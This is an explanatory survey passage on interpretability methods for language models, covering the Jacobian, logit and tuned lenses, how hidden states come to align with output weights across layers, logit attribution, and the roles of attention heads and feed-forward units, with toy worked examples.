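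### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, to translate states without training a map to predict the output. It is based on how the final state would respond to a very small change in the middle state.

They run the model on a prompt and use backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's slopes, to get a Jacobian. This is a matrix of the rates at which each number in one vector changes with each number in another. Here it relates the hidden state at layer l and position t to the final state at position t′, which is either t or a later position. They average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

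J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t) over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a hidden state by J_l carries it to the end of the model, where the usual normalization and output weights turn it into scores:

logits at layer l = W_U · norm(J_l h_l)

In the made-up model, J_l is the matrix that turns states back by 90 degrees. It maps (−1, 2) to (2, 1), and "Paris" ranks first. If J_l leaves every state unchanged, the result is the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the final state in the formula is the state before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

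A fitted map and a Jacobian each provide one matrix per layer, but they treat later computation differently. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains that a fitted map predicts the model's final representation, including associations that later layers will add. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further processing.

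A made-up example shows how a fitted line and an averaged Jacobian differ. Let x be how strongly a middle state represents France, with x = 2 in the 1% of contexts that concern France and x = 0 in the rest. A later layer adds nothing to the score for "Paris" until x passes 1, then adds 4 for each unit above 1, so it adds 4 at x = 2. A line fitted to the two cases (0 at x = 0, 4 at x = 2) has a slope of 2, so it predicts the full 4 before the later layer has acted. The layer's actual slope is 4 in the 1% of contexts that concern France and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.04, so the averaged Jacobian predicts only 0.08 at x = 2. Its prediction is this small because the later layer is inactive in most contexts. If the layer added 2 for every unit of x in every context, both methods would predict the full 4.

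Averaging also loses information because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, the true Jacobian depends on the prompt and the position. The paper's method sorts each layer's states into eight clusters and averages the Jacobians separately for each. The choice of target can matter too. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that pass the state through the same layers repeatedly. A Jacobian lens aimed at the last state failed on these models, but it worked when aimed at a target that the earlier state could effectively reach.

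### Intermediate steps and swap tests

When Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On the Mars prompt, it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". When Claude Opus 4.5 processed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed the steps in order. The number 21 reached the top rank at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

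Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the hidden state to test whether the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, since these readings don't show that it does. The lens defines a direction in each layer for every token (a row of W_U J_l). They measured how much of the hidden state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state alone. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

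They repeated this on 50 factual prompts with an unstated middle step, replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% each for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "spider" worked only because it already contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth, so this explanation is unlikely.

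The Jacobian lens also recovered known intermediate steps better than the other lenses on six sets of prompts, even when it was averaged over only 10 prompts. It beat the logit lens modestly on factual questions that require an intermediate step and by more on others, such as arithmetic and rhyming. The tuned lens came last. Nanda reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives.

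Part of the advantage comes from averaging over later positions, which lets the lens pick up words the model might output further on. Nanda notes that versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in these tests. A high score for "spider" therefore means the state tends to make the model output "spider" at some point, not necessarily as the next token.

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens produced mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues can't say whether those layers lack the kind of content the lens is meant to detect or the lens fails to read it. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so in a scenario involving blackmail it showed the fragment "black".

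### A replication on GPT-2

An independent replication compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small, measuring how highly each ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for that token was between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's was in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two. On GPT-2 Medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the other layer was effectively a tie, with median ranks of 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens.

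The replication first averaged over 30 text sequences, but using 150 did not change the outcome. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's early ranks about twentyfold, but the lens still lost at every layer.

This agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found in Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens best predicted the model's own next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise distinguishes the logit and tuned lenses, which mainly estimate the next token, from the Jacobian lens, which describes how a state influences outputs. The GPT-2 test did not measure whether the Jacobian lens recovers intermediate steps such as "spider".

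Another of its results is harder to explain this way: the Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens one to five positions further ahead, even though its average includes later positions. The two lenses may still measure different things, because making a word more likely at some later point is different from predicting a particular token. The method may also work poorly on models as small as GPT-2. Testing it on known intermediate steps in GPT-2 would help decide between these explanations.

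In studies of commitment, the Jacobian lens is a poor choice for finding the layer where the next token becomes the leading prediction. Although the lens corrects for differences in coordinates between layers, its agreement with Sonnet 4.5's next token stayed low through the middle layers and jumped in the last few. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the jump as a switch from intermediate concepts to the token the model is about to output.

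### One hidden state, two languages

Both translated lenses depend on the text used to fit them. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden states. One prompt was a question in Chinese about the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens showed "London" and the Chinese lens showed 伦敦, the Chinese word for London.

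Lenses fitted on different languages, with 100 texts per language, often gave different top tokens for the same prompt. Across 80 prompts and four layers, their top tokens differed in 51% to 80% of cases on Qwen3.5-9B, depending on the layer. On Ministral-3-8B they differed in 64% to 100% of cases, while two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language differed in only 1% to 10%. Trained translations related to the tuned lens also gave different readings across languages.

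When Sonnet 4.5 answered a question in Chinese about the opposite of "small", the Jacobian lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took this as a sign that the model in some sense thinks in English. They also swapped the English directions for "big" and "long", which changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long". The swap shows that the model uses those directions, but a lens fitted on Chinese might label similar directions with Chinese words. That possibility weakens the case that the model thinks in English.

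To see what such readings share, He and colleagues break down the output weights themselves. Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, approximates each token's output row as the average row plus a weighted sum of a few feature directions, drawn from a large set that all tokens share:

w_v = w̄ + z_(v,1) d_1 + z_(v,2) d_2 + … + r_v

Here d_i is a feature direction, z_(v,i) is its weight in token v's row, and r_v is the part of the row that the features don't capture. In the main tests, each row uses at most 256 features. The method learns the features from the output rows and needs no text to fit a translation, but one part of the training objective uses final states from English passages to keep the top token's logit accurate.

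When a lens passes a state x to the output weights, feature i contributes (z_(A,i) − z_(B,i)) · (d_i · x) to the margin of token A over token B. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens gave "bug" a margin of 20.37 over "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. The features accounted for 20.43 and the leftover part for −0.06. The largest contributions came from features related to software defects. The margin alone could not show this, because "bug" has the same output row in both senses.

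In the London example, the same feature contributed most to the top token's score under both lenses. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, this was true for 75% of prompts, although the top tokens differed on 51%. Across all four layers, when the top tokens differed, the same feature still contributed most in 44% of cases on Qwen3.5-9B and about 60% on Ministral-3-8B. So when the lenses differ, they often give different words for a similar idea.

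The breakdown is approximate. Across six models, the features alone gave the right sign and an error below 50% for 72% to 81% of the margins tested. Training with a different random seed can also divide the same score among different features.

A researcher who tracks only "London" could get different commitment depths from two lenses, even though the model and its hidden states are the same. Tracking both words, or refitting the lens on other text, would expose the problem.

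| Method | What it assumes | What it needs | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Middle layers share the last layer's coordinates | Only the model | Answers stored in other coordinates, especially in early layers |
| Tuned lens | One affine map per layer can approximate the final output | Text and a trained map for each layer | Intermediate steps; whether the model or the map made the prediction |
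| Jacobian lens | The average effect of small changes applies to the state being read | Text and backpropagation through the model | The next token; early layers; concepts longer than one token; effects specific to one context |
| Sparse Readout Prism | A limited number of shared features can approximate each output row | One training run on the output rows, some final states, and a lens to supply the state | Anything the lens missed; details the features fail to capture |

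## How alignment changes from the first layer to the last

In most models tested, hidden states separate the possible answers well before they point toward the correct answer's row of the output weights. Separability rises in the early layers and then levels off, while readout alignment rises later. The layer where alignment rises depends on the model, the task, the kind of token and the lens used.

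### Separability first, alignment later

Yang and colleagues measured both properties at every layer of seven models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma with 2 and 7 billion. They used six datasets, which involve classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), sentences as subjective or objective (SUBJ), questions by the kind of answer they call for (TREC), and pairs of statements by whether one follows from the other (SNLI, RTE and CB). Each prompt contained eight solved examples, called demonstrations, followed by the query. They took the measurements at the query's last token, where the model predicts the label.

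In the early layers of the 80-layer Llama2-70B, separability rose quickly while directional alignment stayed low. Separability then leveled off, and all the directional measures and output alignment rose together. The other six models showed the same order.

Yang and colleagues also tracked the effective dimension, which estimates how many directions the states vary along. It is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each direction. Two directions with variances of 5 and 5 give 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. The effective dimension rose at first, then began to fall when alignment started to climb. The fall means that the states' variance was concentrating along fewer directions.

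Without demonstrations, separability was almost as high, but alignment rose much less, the effective dimension never fell, and accuracy was close to zero. Llama3-8B labeled 0.3% of queries correctly without demonstrations and 76.2% with eight, and the two smaller Llama 2 models improved about as much. Yang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help mainly by improving alignment.

Guessing between two labels would give 50% accuracy, so an accuracy of 0.3% means the models mostly wrote words that were not labels. The SST-2 prompt ends with "Sentiment:" and, without demonstrations, doesn't specify that the answer should be "positive" rather than "good". Much of the improvement may come from learning which words count as answers. That can't explain all of the improvement, because the directional measures, which compare only the label rows with each other, also rose.

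*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis et al., 2026) repeated the layer measurements on Llama-3-8B with SST-2, TREC and AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. On all three datasets, a linear probe's accuracy peaked in the early to middle layers, while the cosine between the hidden state and the correct label's output row rose sharply only in the final layers. The original study also used this model and two of the datasets, so this is better evidence that the measurements are repeatable than that they generalize.

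In another experiment in the same paper, Choraria and colleagues computed the average change that demonstrations make to the hidden state, then added a scaled copy of that vector to the state of each SST-2 review processed without demonstrations. The vector is the same for every review, so it shifts each token's score by a fixed amount and carries no information about which reviews are positive. With the best combination of layers and scaling, accuracy still reached about 86%, compared with about 95% for real demonstrations. The states of positive and negative reviews must therefore have already differed along the difference between the two labels' output-weight rows, and a fixed offset was enough to make most of that difference usable. Accuracy was much lower on AG-News and TREC, which have four and six labels.

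### What changes the height and timing of the rise

Yang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 24 in steps of four. Between 4 and 24 demonstrations, separability barely changed, while the alignment curves kept their shape and moved upward. Choosing demonstrations similar to the query, instead of random ones, also raised accuracy and alignment.

Replacing the labels with symbols delayed the rise. The demonstrations marked negative reviews with "@" and positive ones with "#", and the model had to do the same. To see what the states represented, Yang and colleagues found the directions along which they varied most and used the output weights to decode those directions into tokens. On SST-2, "positive" appeared among the top tokens at layer 25 of Llama2-70B, but "@" did not appear until layer 41. On SNLI, "False" appeared at layer 24 and the symbols at layer 45. The ordinary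 label words remained among the top tokens up to the last layers and competed with the symbols, which probably contributed to the lower accuracy.

This test separates representing the answer from preparing to write it. The two are hard to tell apart with ordinary labels, because the word for the answer is also the word the model has to write. At layer 30, the states already varied along a direction related to the review's sentiment, but their alignment with the row for "@" showed little sign of it.

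The layer at which label words first appear also varies by dataset. With ordinary labels, it was layer 19 for TREC, layer 21 for SST-2 and layer 52 for SUBJ. For SUBJ, the top tokens at layer 51 included "opinion", "facts" and "plot", which relate to the distinction between subjective and objective sentences, and "objective" appeared among the top tokens at layer 52.

Unrelated content in the state can also favor the wrong tokens and hide a label that is already present. Yang and colleagues kept only the ten directions along which the states varied most, replaced the rest with its average, and applied the output weights. Accuracy rose by more than 10 points in some layers, especially those just after alignment began to increase, so unrelated content caused part of the low alignment in those layers.

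### From the current token to the next one

Alignment should also rise with depth outside classification tasks, because the hidden state at each position starts as the embedding of the current token, while training rewards the model for predicting the next one. The current token's embedding stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

In a model with tied embeddings, this gives the current token a high logit at the start. Suppose the vector for "musical" is (4, 0), the vector for "chord" is (0, 3), and the text reads "musical chord". At the position of "musical", the state starts as (4, 0), so the logits are 16 for "musical" and 0 for "chord". If every layer adds (0, 1), the logit for "chord" grows by 3 per layer and passes 16 at the sixth layer. Simple rescaling by the final normalization would not change which token has the higher logit. The logit lens would therefore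 show "musical" for five layers and then switch to "chord", even though every layer adds the same vector.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, looked for this switch in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They first applied the logit lens to a passage from a Wikipedia article on the Fourier transform. In layers 0 to 6, the top token was mostly the input token. In layers 21 to 26, it was usually the next token of the text or something close in meaning. In the layers between, it was often an unrelated word or a fragment of code. At the word "chord", for example, the top token was "chord" up to layer 9, mostly "itself" from layer 11 to layer 17, and "into", the next word in the text, from layer 18.

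These layer ranges come from a single passage, and they varied by position within it. At "musical", the input token remained the lens's top token until layer 20 and was then replaced by "instrument", although the text continues with "chord". Lys and colleagues therefore also checked 1,000 passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each layer, they counted how often the input token and the reference token were among the lens's top five, and measured the state's cosine with each token's embedding. The transition came around layer 17. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B made a similar transition at other depths.

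Billa found a matching pattern in Gemma-2-2B with a different test. On five families of prompts with known answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", the logit lens never ranked the correct token first in layers 0 to 15. Correct answers emerged sharply between layers 18 and 24. The highest accuracy at any layer ranged from 28% for geography to 71% for sequences. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy for every family peaked in the last quarter of the layers.

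GPT-2 also has tied embeddings, but nostalgebraist found that its readout under the lens moved away from the input token after a single layer. The input token's head start explains why a model needs to shift toward the next token, but it doesn't determine how many layers the shift takes.

Lys and colleagues also tested whether the lingering input token makes predictions worse. They trained GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters and let some of them learn where to weaken the existing stream before adding a layer's output. These models scored 0.3 to 0.8 points higher on four benchmarks than ordinary ones, which suggests that the lingering token makes predictions slightly worse. The current token is often useful for predicting the next, so keeping it in the stream can also help.

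### Early guesses and later refinement

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B while the models predicted the next token of Wikipedia passages. Very common tokens dominated the early layers' top predictions. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus made up more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions.

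The first layer's top token was usually not the model's final choice. The two differed about 80% of the time when the first layer's token was one of the ten most frequent, and almost always when it was outside the 1,000 most frequent. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In their account, the model starts with common words because it has little context, and later layers replace them with words that fit.

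The guesses may come from the lens more than from the model. When a state contains little information about the next token, a tuned lens can best match the model's final output by giving each token its average probability, and the lens's constant term alone can produce those probabilities. In the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, the plain logit lens shows the input token instead.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens exaggerates common tokens. They trained versions of the lens in which the most frequent token influenced training a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early readings. They also found that the lens gave frequent tokens about the same average probability at each layer as the final layer did. These results make a simple training bias less likely and support the claim that early states contain little information about the specific next token. They don't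 show that later layers start from a guess of "the" and revise it.

### Function words, content words and facts

The layer at which a model's final prediction first becomes the top-ranked token depends on the type of token. In the same study, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5, on average, in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it at about layer 20.

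This comparison favors common words. If the lens ranks "the" first in the early layers of many contexts, it will match the model's final choice early whenever that choice is "the", even if the state contains no evidence for it yet. Comparing these cases with contexts where "the" ranks first early but the model ends up choosing another word would show how much of the difference reflects evidence in the state.

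*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) found a similar order by using the plain logit lens to track the reference token across 2,500 sentences. A token counted as settled at the first layer from which its rank did not change for five layers. In Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, the average settling layer was 21.9 for conjunctions, about 25 for determiners and prepositions, about 27 for nouns and verbs, and 27.9 for proper nouns. These averages exclude tokens that settled before layer 10, where Rathi considered the lens unreliable.

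The gap between word types partly reflects how predictable the words are. A token that never settled received the value 28. If the count starts at the first of the five stable layers, a token that did settle can't have a value above 24, so an average of 27.9 means that more than 95% of proper nouns never settled. A reference token ranked in the thousands rarely settles, because its rank almost always changes between layers. 81.4% of verbs never ranked first at any layer, compared with 32.6% of determiners. The averages therefore mix how late the model predicts a word with how often it fails to predict it.

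Rathi also looked at reference tokens that rose sharply in rank only in the last quarter of the layers. The model's final prediction was wrong for 86.1% of them, even when the scoring accepted synonyms and similar words. A reference token can therefore rise steeply in the late layers, for example from 20,000th to 50th, without reaching first place.

Facts take longer to appear than function words. Gupta and colleagues used questions that the models answered correctly and recorded when each token of the answer first ranked first under the tuned lens:

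| Answer token | Average layer in Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|
| Answer of one token | 15 |
| First token of a three-token answer | 27 |
| Second token of a three-token answer | 20 |
| Third token of a three-token answer | 12 |

In Llama3-8B, one-token answers appeared at about layer 20 and the first token of longer answers at about layer 25. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token takes longest because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. But the answers may also differ in ways other than length. For example, a name that the tokenizer splits into three tokens may be rarer than a one-token name. It is easier to explain why later tokens take fewer layers, since the model hardly needs to recall the fact to predict "City" after "New York".

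### Finding the options before choosing one

When a question has a fixed set of answers, the valid options tend to be readable from a model's intermediate layers before its choice among them is. Gupta and colleagues gave models four demonstrations followed by a question from one of four datasets, including SST-2 and the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Under the tuned lens, the valid options (A, B, C and D for MMLU) usually outranked the rest of the vocabulary within the first half of the layers, but their order kept changing in later layers. In Pythia-6.9B, A had an advantage in the middle layers on MMLU, and "positive" led on average until the last layer on SST-2.

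An experiment tested the two steps without the lens by inserting the hidden state from a sentiment question at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when the state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from later layers. The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens showed that all the valid options had reached the top. By that layer, the state determined which set of answers the model would use, although the experiment doesn't show when the model settled on one of them.

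Choraria and colleagues also found that demonstrations narrow the candidates to the label words, but in the later layers of Llama-3-8B. They used the plain output weights, which may explain the difference. Billa likewise found that correct answers became readable two to five layers earlier with a tuned lens than with the logit lens.

Alignment on a classification task can therefore rise both because the labels overtake the rest of the vocabulary and because the correct label overtakes the other labels. The correct label's probability or rank in the full vocabulary reflects both changes, but its margin over another label reflects only the second. For example, if all four answer letters in a multiple-choice task gain 10 logits, each letter's probability may jump from near zero to about 25% without the model favoring any of them.

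### Organized early, aligned late

All these curves measure how hidden states align with the output rows of particular tokens. Comparing the hidden states with one another can show that a layer is already organized for prediction, even when alignment with any single row doesn't show it.

Lombardo and colleagues found three phases in the eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models they tested. In the first, the part of the state space that carries predictions takes on a stable form. It changes little in the second, and in the third it turns toward the output weights. The readings from their trained lens improved through all three phases. Each layer's addition was nearly perpendicular to the existing state in every phase, so the size of that angle would not show where one phase ends and the next begins.

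Information from the prompt can be easier to recover from an earlier layer than from the last one, and training can widen the difference. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested this with probes on seven training checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The gap in accuracy between the best layer and the last layer grew steadily over training, reaching 0.317. Probes on the last layer were still 2.3 times as accurate as guessing among the options in the prompt, and the paper cautions that the gap does not show that the information disappears there.

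The same paper also compared two probes at a fixed middle layer of Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B. One was restricted to directions derived from the model's gradients, and the other to the directions that separate the averages of the different answers. As the models trained, the first probe's performance fell relative to the second's. This did not happen in Pythia-6.9B, so the change may be limited to smaller models.

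A layer can be well organized and still have low alignment with the target. One reason is the change of coordinates that translated lenses are designed to correct. If this change applies the same rotation to every state in a layer, the distances between states stay the same, so states from contexts with the same next word stay close together.

The other reason is that choosing between two likely tokens may depend on a very small part of the state. Suppose contexts about drinks have states near (10, 0) and contexts about the weather have states near (−10, 0). The output rows are (1, 5) for "cup" and (1.2, −5) for "glass". A state of (10, 0.1) gives "cup" a logit of 10.5 and "glass" 11.5. If later layers move the state to (10, 0.5), the logits become 12.5 and 9.5. The margin of "cup" over "glass" rises from −1 to 3, but the state moves only 0.4, or 2% of the distance between the two kinds of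 context, so a measure based on distances would find almost no change.

Real output weights have a similar property. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) sorted the directions of the final hidden state in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models by how strongly the output weights amplify them, then altered the state along the weakest 5%. These changes moved the logits less overall than random changes of the same length, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. The weakest directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading tokens, while most of the vocabulary varies little along them.

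Xu tested only the final state, so applying this finding to middle layers is an inference. If it holds there, a middle layer could already group contexts by the kind of word that should come next and still lack the small difference that ranks "cup" above "glass".

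## Which components move the state toward the target

Each layer's attention heads and feed-forward network add vectors to the hidden state, and together these vectors can turn it toward the target. The attention heads work in parallel. Each one assigns a weight to every position so far, combines information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the state. A researcher can estimate how much each component raised or lowered the target's logit by scoring the vector it added against the target's output row.

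### Splitting a logit into contributions

Before normalization, the final state is the token embedding plus everything the components have added. The dot product of a row with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, so the target's logit splits in the same way. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gives the formula for a model with RMSNorm:

contribution of c to token t = w_t · (γ ⊙ c) / rms(h_L)

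c is the vector a component added, w_t is the token's output row, and γ is the normalization's vector of learned factors, which multiplies c element by element. The divisor, rms(h_L), is the root mean square of the final state, a measure of its size. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution.

Suppose a one-layer model has output rows (3, 1) for "Paris", (2, 0) for "Lyon" and (0, 3) for "the", and all its learned factors are 1. The final state is (14, 2), which has a root mean square of 10.

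| Component | Vector added | "Paris" | "Lyon" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (2, 2) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Attention | (5, −1) | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Feed-forward | (7, 1) | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | (14, 2) | 4.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

The feed-forward network supplies half the logit of "Paris" and half of its margin over "Lyon", but removing the network would change neither. The remaining state, (7, 1), has a root mean square of 5, so it still normalizes to (1.4, 0.2). Attribution treats the divisor, the root mean square, as fixed, but in a real run it shrinks when the state does.

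This error can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared each attention head's attributed contribution in a GPT-2 model with its true direct effect on the logits. The two differed by about 49% of the true effect on average, and by 0% in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. The contributions also add up only in logits, not in probabilities. *IG-Lens* (2026) instead divides the target's probability among the layers.

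*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that later heads can amplify or cancel an earlier contribution. A later feed-forward network can also turn a vector unrelated to the target's row into one that points toward that row. Direct attribution then credits only the later network.

When a component is removed, the rest of the model can make up for part of the loss, an effect known as self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes three heads that copy a name from the prompt to the output. Removing them changed the contributions of later heads, which made up for part of the loss. Two heads that normally push the name's logit down accounted for 39% of this recovery. The final normalization also contributes to self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that when a head was removed and the output of every later component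 was held fixed, the change in normalization alone recovered a significant part of the logit difference.

Oskin measured the combined effect in a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, counting each feed-forward unit and each of a head's 64 channels as a separate component. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the highest contributions lowered the logit of the target, here the model's own top prediction, by only 42% to 50% of the predicted amount. On the released GPT-2, the ratio was negative, meaning that the logit rose when components that should have been raising it were removed. Oskin therefore prefers to measure damage by the margin, which cancels any shift common to all logits but not a rescaling, since doubling every logit also doubles the margin.

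Most contributions cancel one another. In Oskin's 12-layer model, the total push away from the predicted token was typically 20 times the net push toward it. The 53 components with the largest contributions, out of 46,080, were enough to reach 90% of the net total. A search also found sets of components, with a median size of 8, that reproduced the prediction when all the others at that position were set to zero.

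Attribution also favors late layers, whose additions reach the output more directly. It assigned the later half of the layers about twice as much credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components from each half changed similar shares of predictions, 32% and 29%. A component that affects the output only by changing what later components compute gets no credit, so finding the heads that prepare information for others requires removing heads and checking how predictions change.

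### Induction heads and previous-token heads

Two types of attention head can work together to continue a pattern. In the prompt "I don't like it. Answer: negative. I like it. Answer:", a previous-token head at "negative" attends to the colon before it and records that colon in the state there. At the final colon, an induction head attends strongly to "negative" because it followed an earlier colon, and copies information about it into the current state. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made this mechanism a leading explanation of how models learn from examples in a prompt.

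Yang and colleagues tested both types on their classification tasks. They ranked all heads by how closely their attention matched each pattern, then set the outputs of the top 10% to zero. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Effect on separability | Effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | – | – |
| Random | 79.13% | Negligible | Negligible |
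| Previous-token | 33.11% | Large drop | Mean-based and composite measures drop |
| Induction | 2.50% | Small | All measures drop sharply |

Induction heads carry label information from the demonstrations to the position where the model answers. This information lies partly along the labels' output rows, so adding it raises the labels' logits. Without these heads, the states for positive and negative reviews remain distinguishable, but they no longer point toward the label words. Accuracy is then 2.50%, so the model must mostly have written words other than the labels, as it did without demonstrations.

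Previous-token heads affect separability for another reason. Every query in a dataset ends with the same token, so any difference between the final states must come from earlier positions. Yang and colleagues conclude that previous-token heads bring in the meaning of the query. But at the final colon, such a head attends mainly to "Answer", so the review's meaning must already have reached that word, either through other heads or by moving one position at a time.

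The drop in mean-based alignment is expected, because that measure falls when the two groups of states overlap more, even if the direction between them stays the same. Yang and colleagues saw little effect on the other alignment measures, which is harder to explain. If induction heads rely on previous-token heads to find the labels, removing the previous-token heads should stop the copying and lower every alignment measure. Enough previous-token heads may have remained, or the induction heads may have found the labels some other way.

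The losses, about 78 and 47 percentage points, add up to more than the model's original accuracy of 80.57%, so they are not separate shares of it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* likewise found that the effect of removing several heads was not the sum of their individual effects.

Copying the correct label can't be the whole explanation either, because both types of head had similar effects when that label did not appear in any demonstration. Related words have similar output rows, so copying "actor" and "singer" might also raise the logit of "writer".

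*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) argues that a different type, function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task itself, drives learning from examples. These heads sit slightly deeper than induction heads and overlap little with them, but they also tend to score fairly high on tests for induction. Because Yang and colleagues removed 10% of heads, their induction group may have included some function-vector heads. Adding that group's outputs to the layer-30 states of queries without demonstrations raised accuracy substantially, and adding the outputs of function-vector heads has a similar effect.

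*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) divides attention heads by their effect on the state. Task-recognition heads keep the state in the region associated with the task's labels. Task-learning heads turn it toward the correct label's output row and away from the others. These roles resemble the two ways alignment can rise on a classification task: the state can become more aligned with the labels than with the rest of the vocabulary, and more aligned with the correct label than with the other labels.

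### How feed-forward networks promote tokens

A feed-forward network contains thousands of units, each with an input vector k and an output vector v that stay fixed after training. In the basic design, the unit takes the dot product of k with the normalized state z, passes it through an activation function φ, and multiplies v by the result:

feed-forward output = sum over units of φ(k · z) · v

A unit promotes a token over its rivals when the vector it adds has a higher dot product with that token's output row than with theirs. With the rows (3, 1) for "Paris" and (2, 0) for "Lyon", a unit with v = (1, 0) and an activation of 2 adds 6 to the score of "Paris" and 4 to that of "Lyon", before the final normalization. With an activation of −2, it lowers both scores by the same amounts, so a unit does not always promote the tokens that v points toward. Negative activations are common in the gated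 networks of many newer models, where Oskin found them in nearly half of the components carrying a prediction.

This view goes back to Geva and colleagues, who in 2021 described the units as a memory of keys and values. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) explains that this description connects the output vectors to predictions in the vocabulary. A 2022 paper by Geva and others described feed-forward layers as building predictions by promoting concepts. For example, "Poland" changed to "Warsaw" in GPT-2 Medium with a single feed-forward addition.

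Most units promote a group of tokens. Oskin labeled components by the predictions they contributed to and found groups such as first names, units of measurement and words that open a sentence. Only about 0.1% of components wrote toward a single token.

The model reaches a specific token by adding up many such contributions, and alignment can rise steeply even when none of them points closely at the target. For a typical contributing component, the cosine between its addition and the direction that favors the predicted token was only 0.07. Adding the contributions together, largest first, raised the cosine to 0.45. This happens because the additions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the parts that point elsewhere build up more slowly than the part they share. For example, 41 perpendicular vectors of equal length, each with a cosine of 0.07, add up to a vector with a cosine of 0.45.

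### What each layer writes

Oskin also compared the components' output vectors directly with the output weights, in six 12-layer models trained for the study. For each vector, Oskin took the highest cosine with any token's centered output row and subtracted the value for a random direction, about 0.14. The table shows the range of the six models' medians.

| Part of the network | Feed-forward | Attention |
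|---|---|---|
| First third | −0.008 to +0.003 | −0.007 to +0.021 |
| Middle third | −0.006 to −0.001 | −0.002 to +0.001 |
| Last third | +0.006 to +0.042 | +0.005 to +0.066 |

The output vectors' alignment clearly exceeded chance only in the last third of the layers, except for early attention in one model (+0.021). This fits a late rise in alignment, but the excess is small, especially in the standard model, where it was +0.006 for feed-forward units and +0.005 for attention. A few heads are strongly aligned, which the medians don't show. In the first layer of the standard model, averages for individual heads ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The state there is still essentially the input token, so this alignment doesn't necessarily favor the next token.

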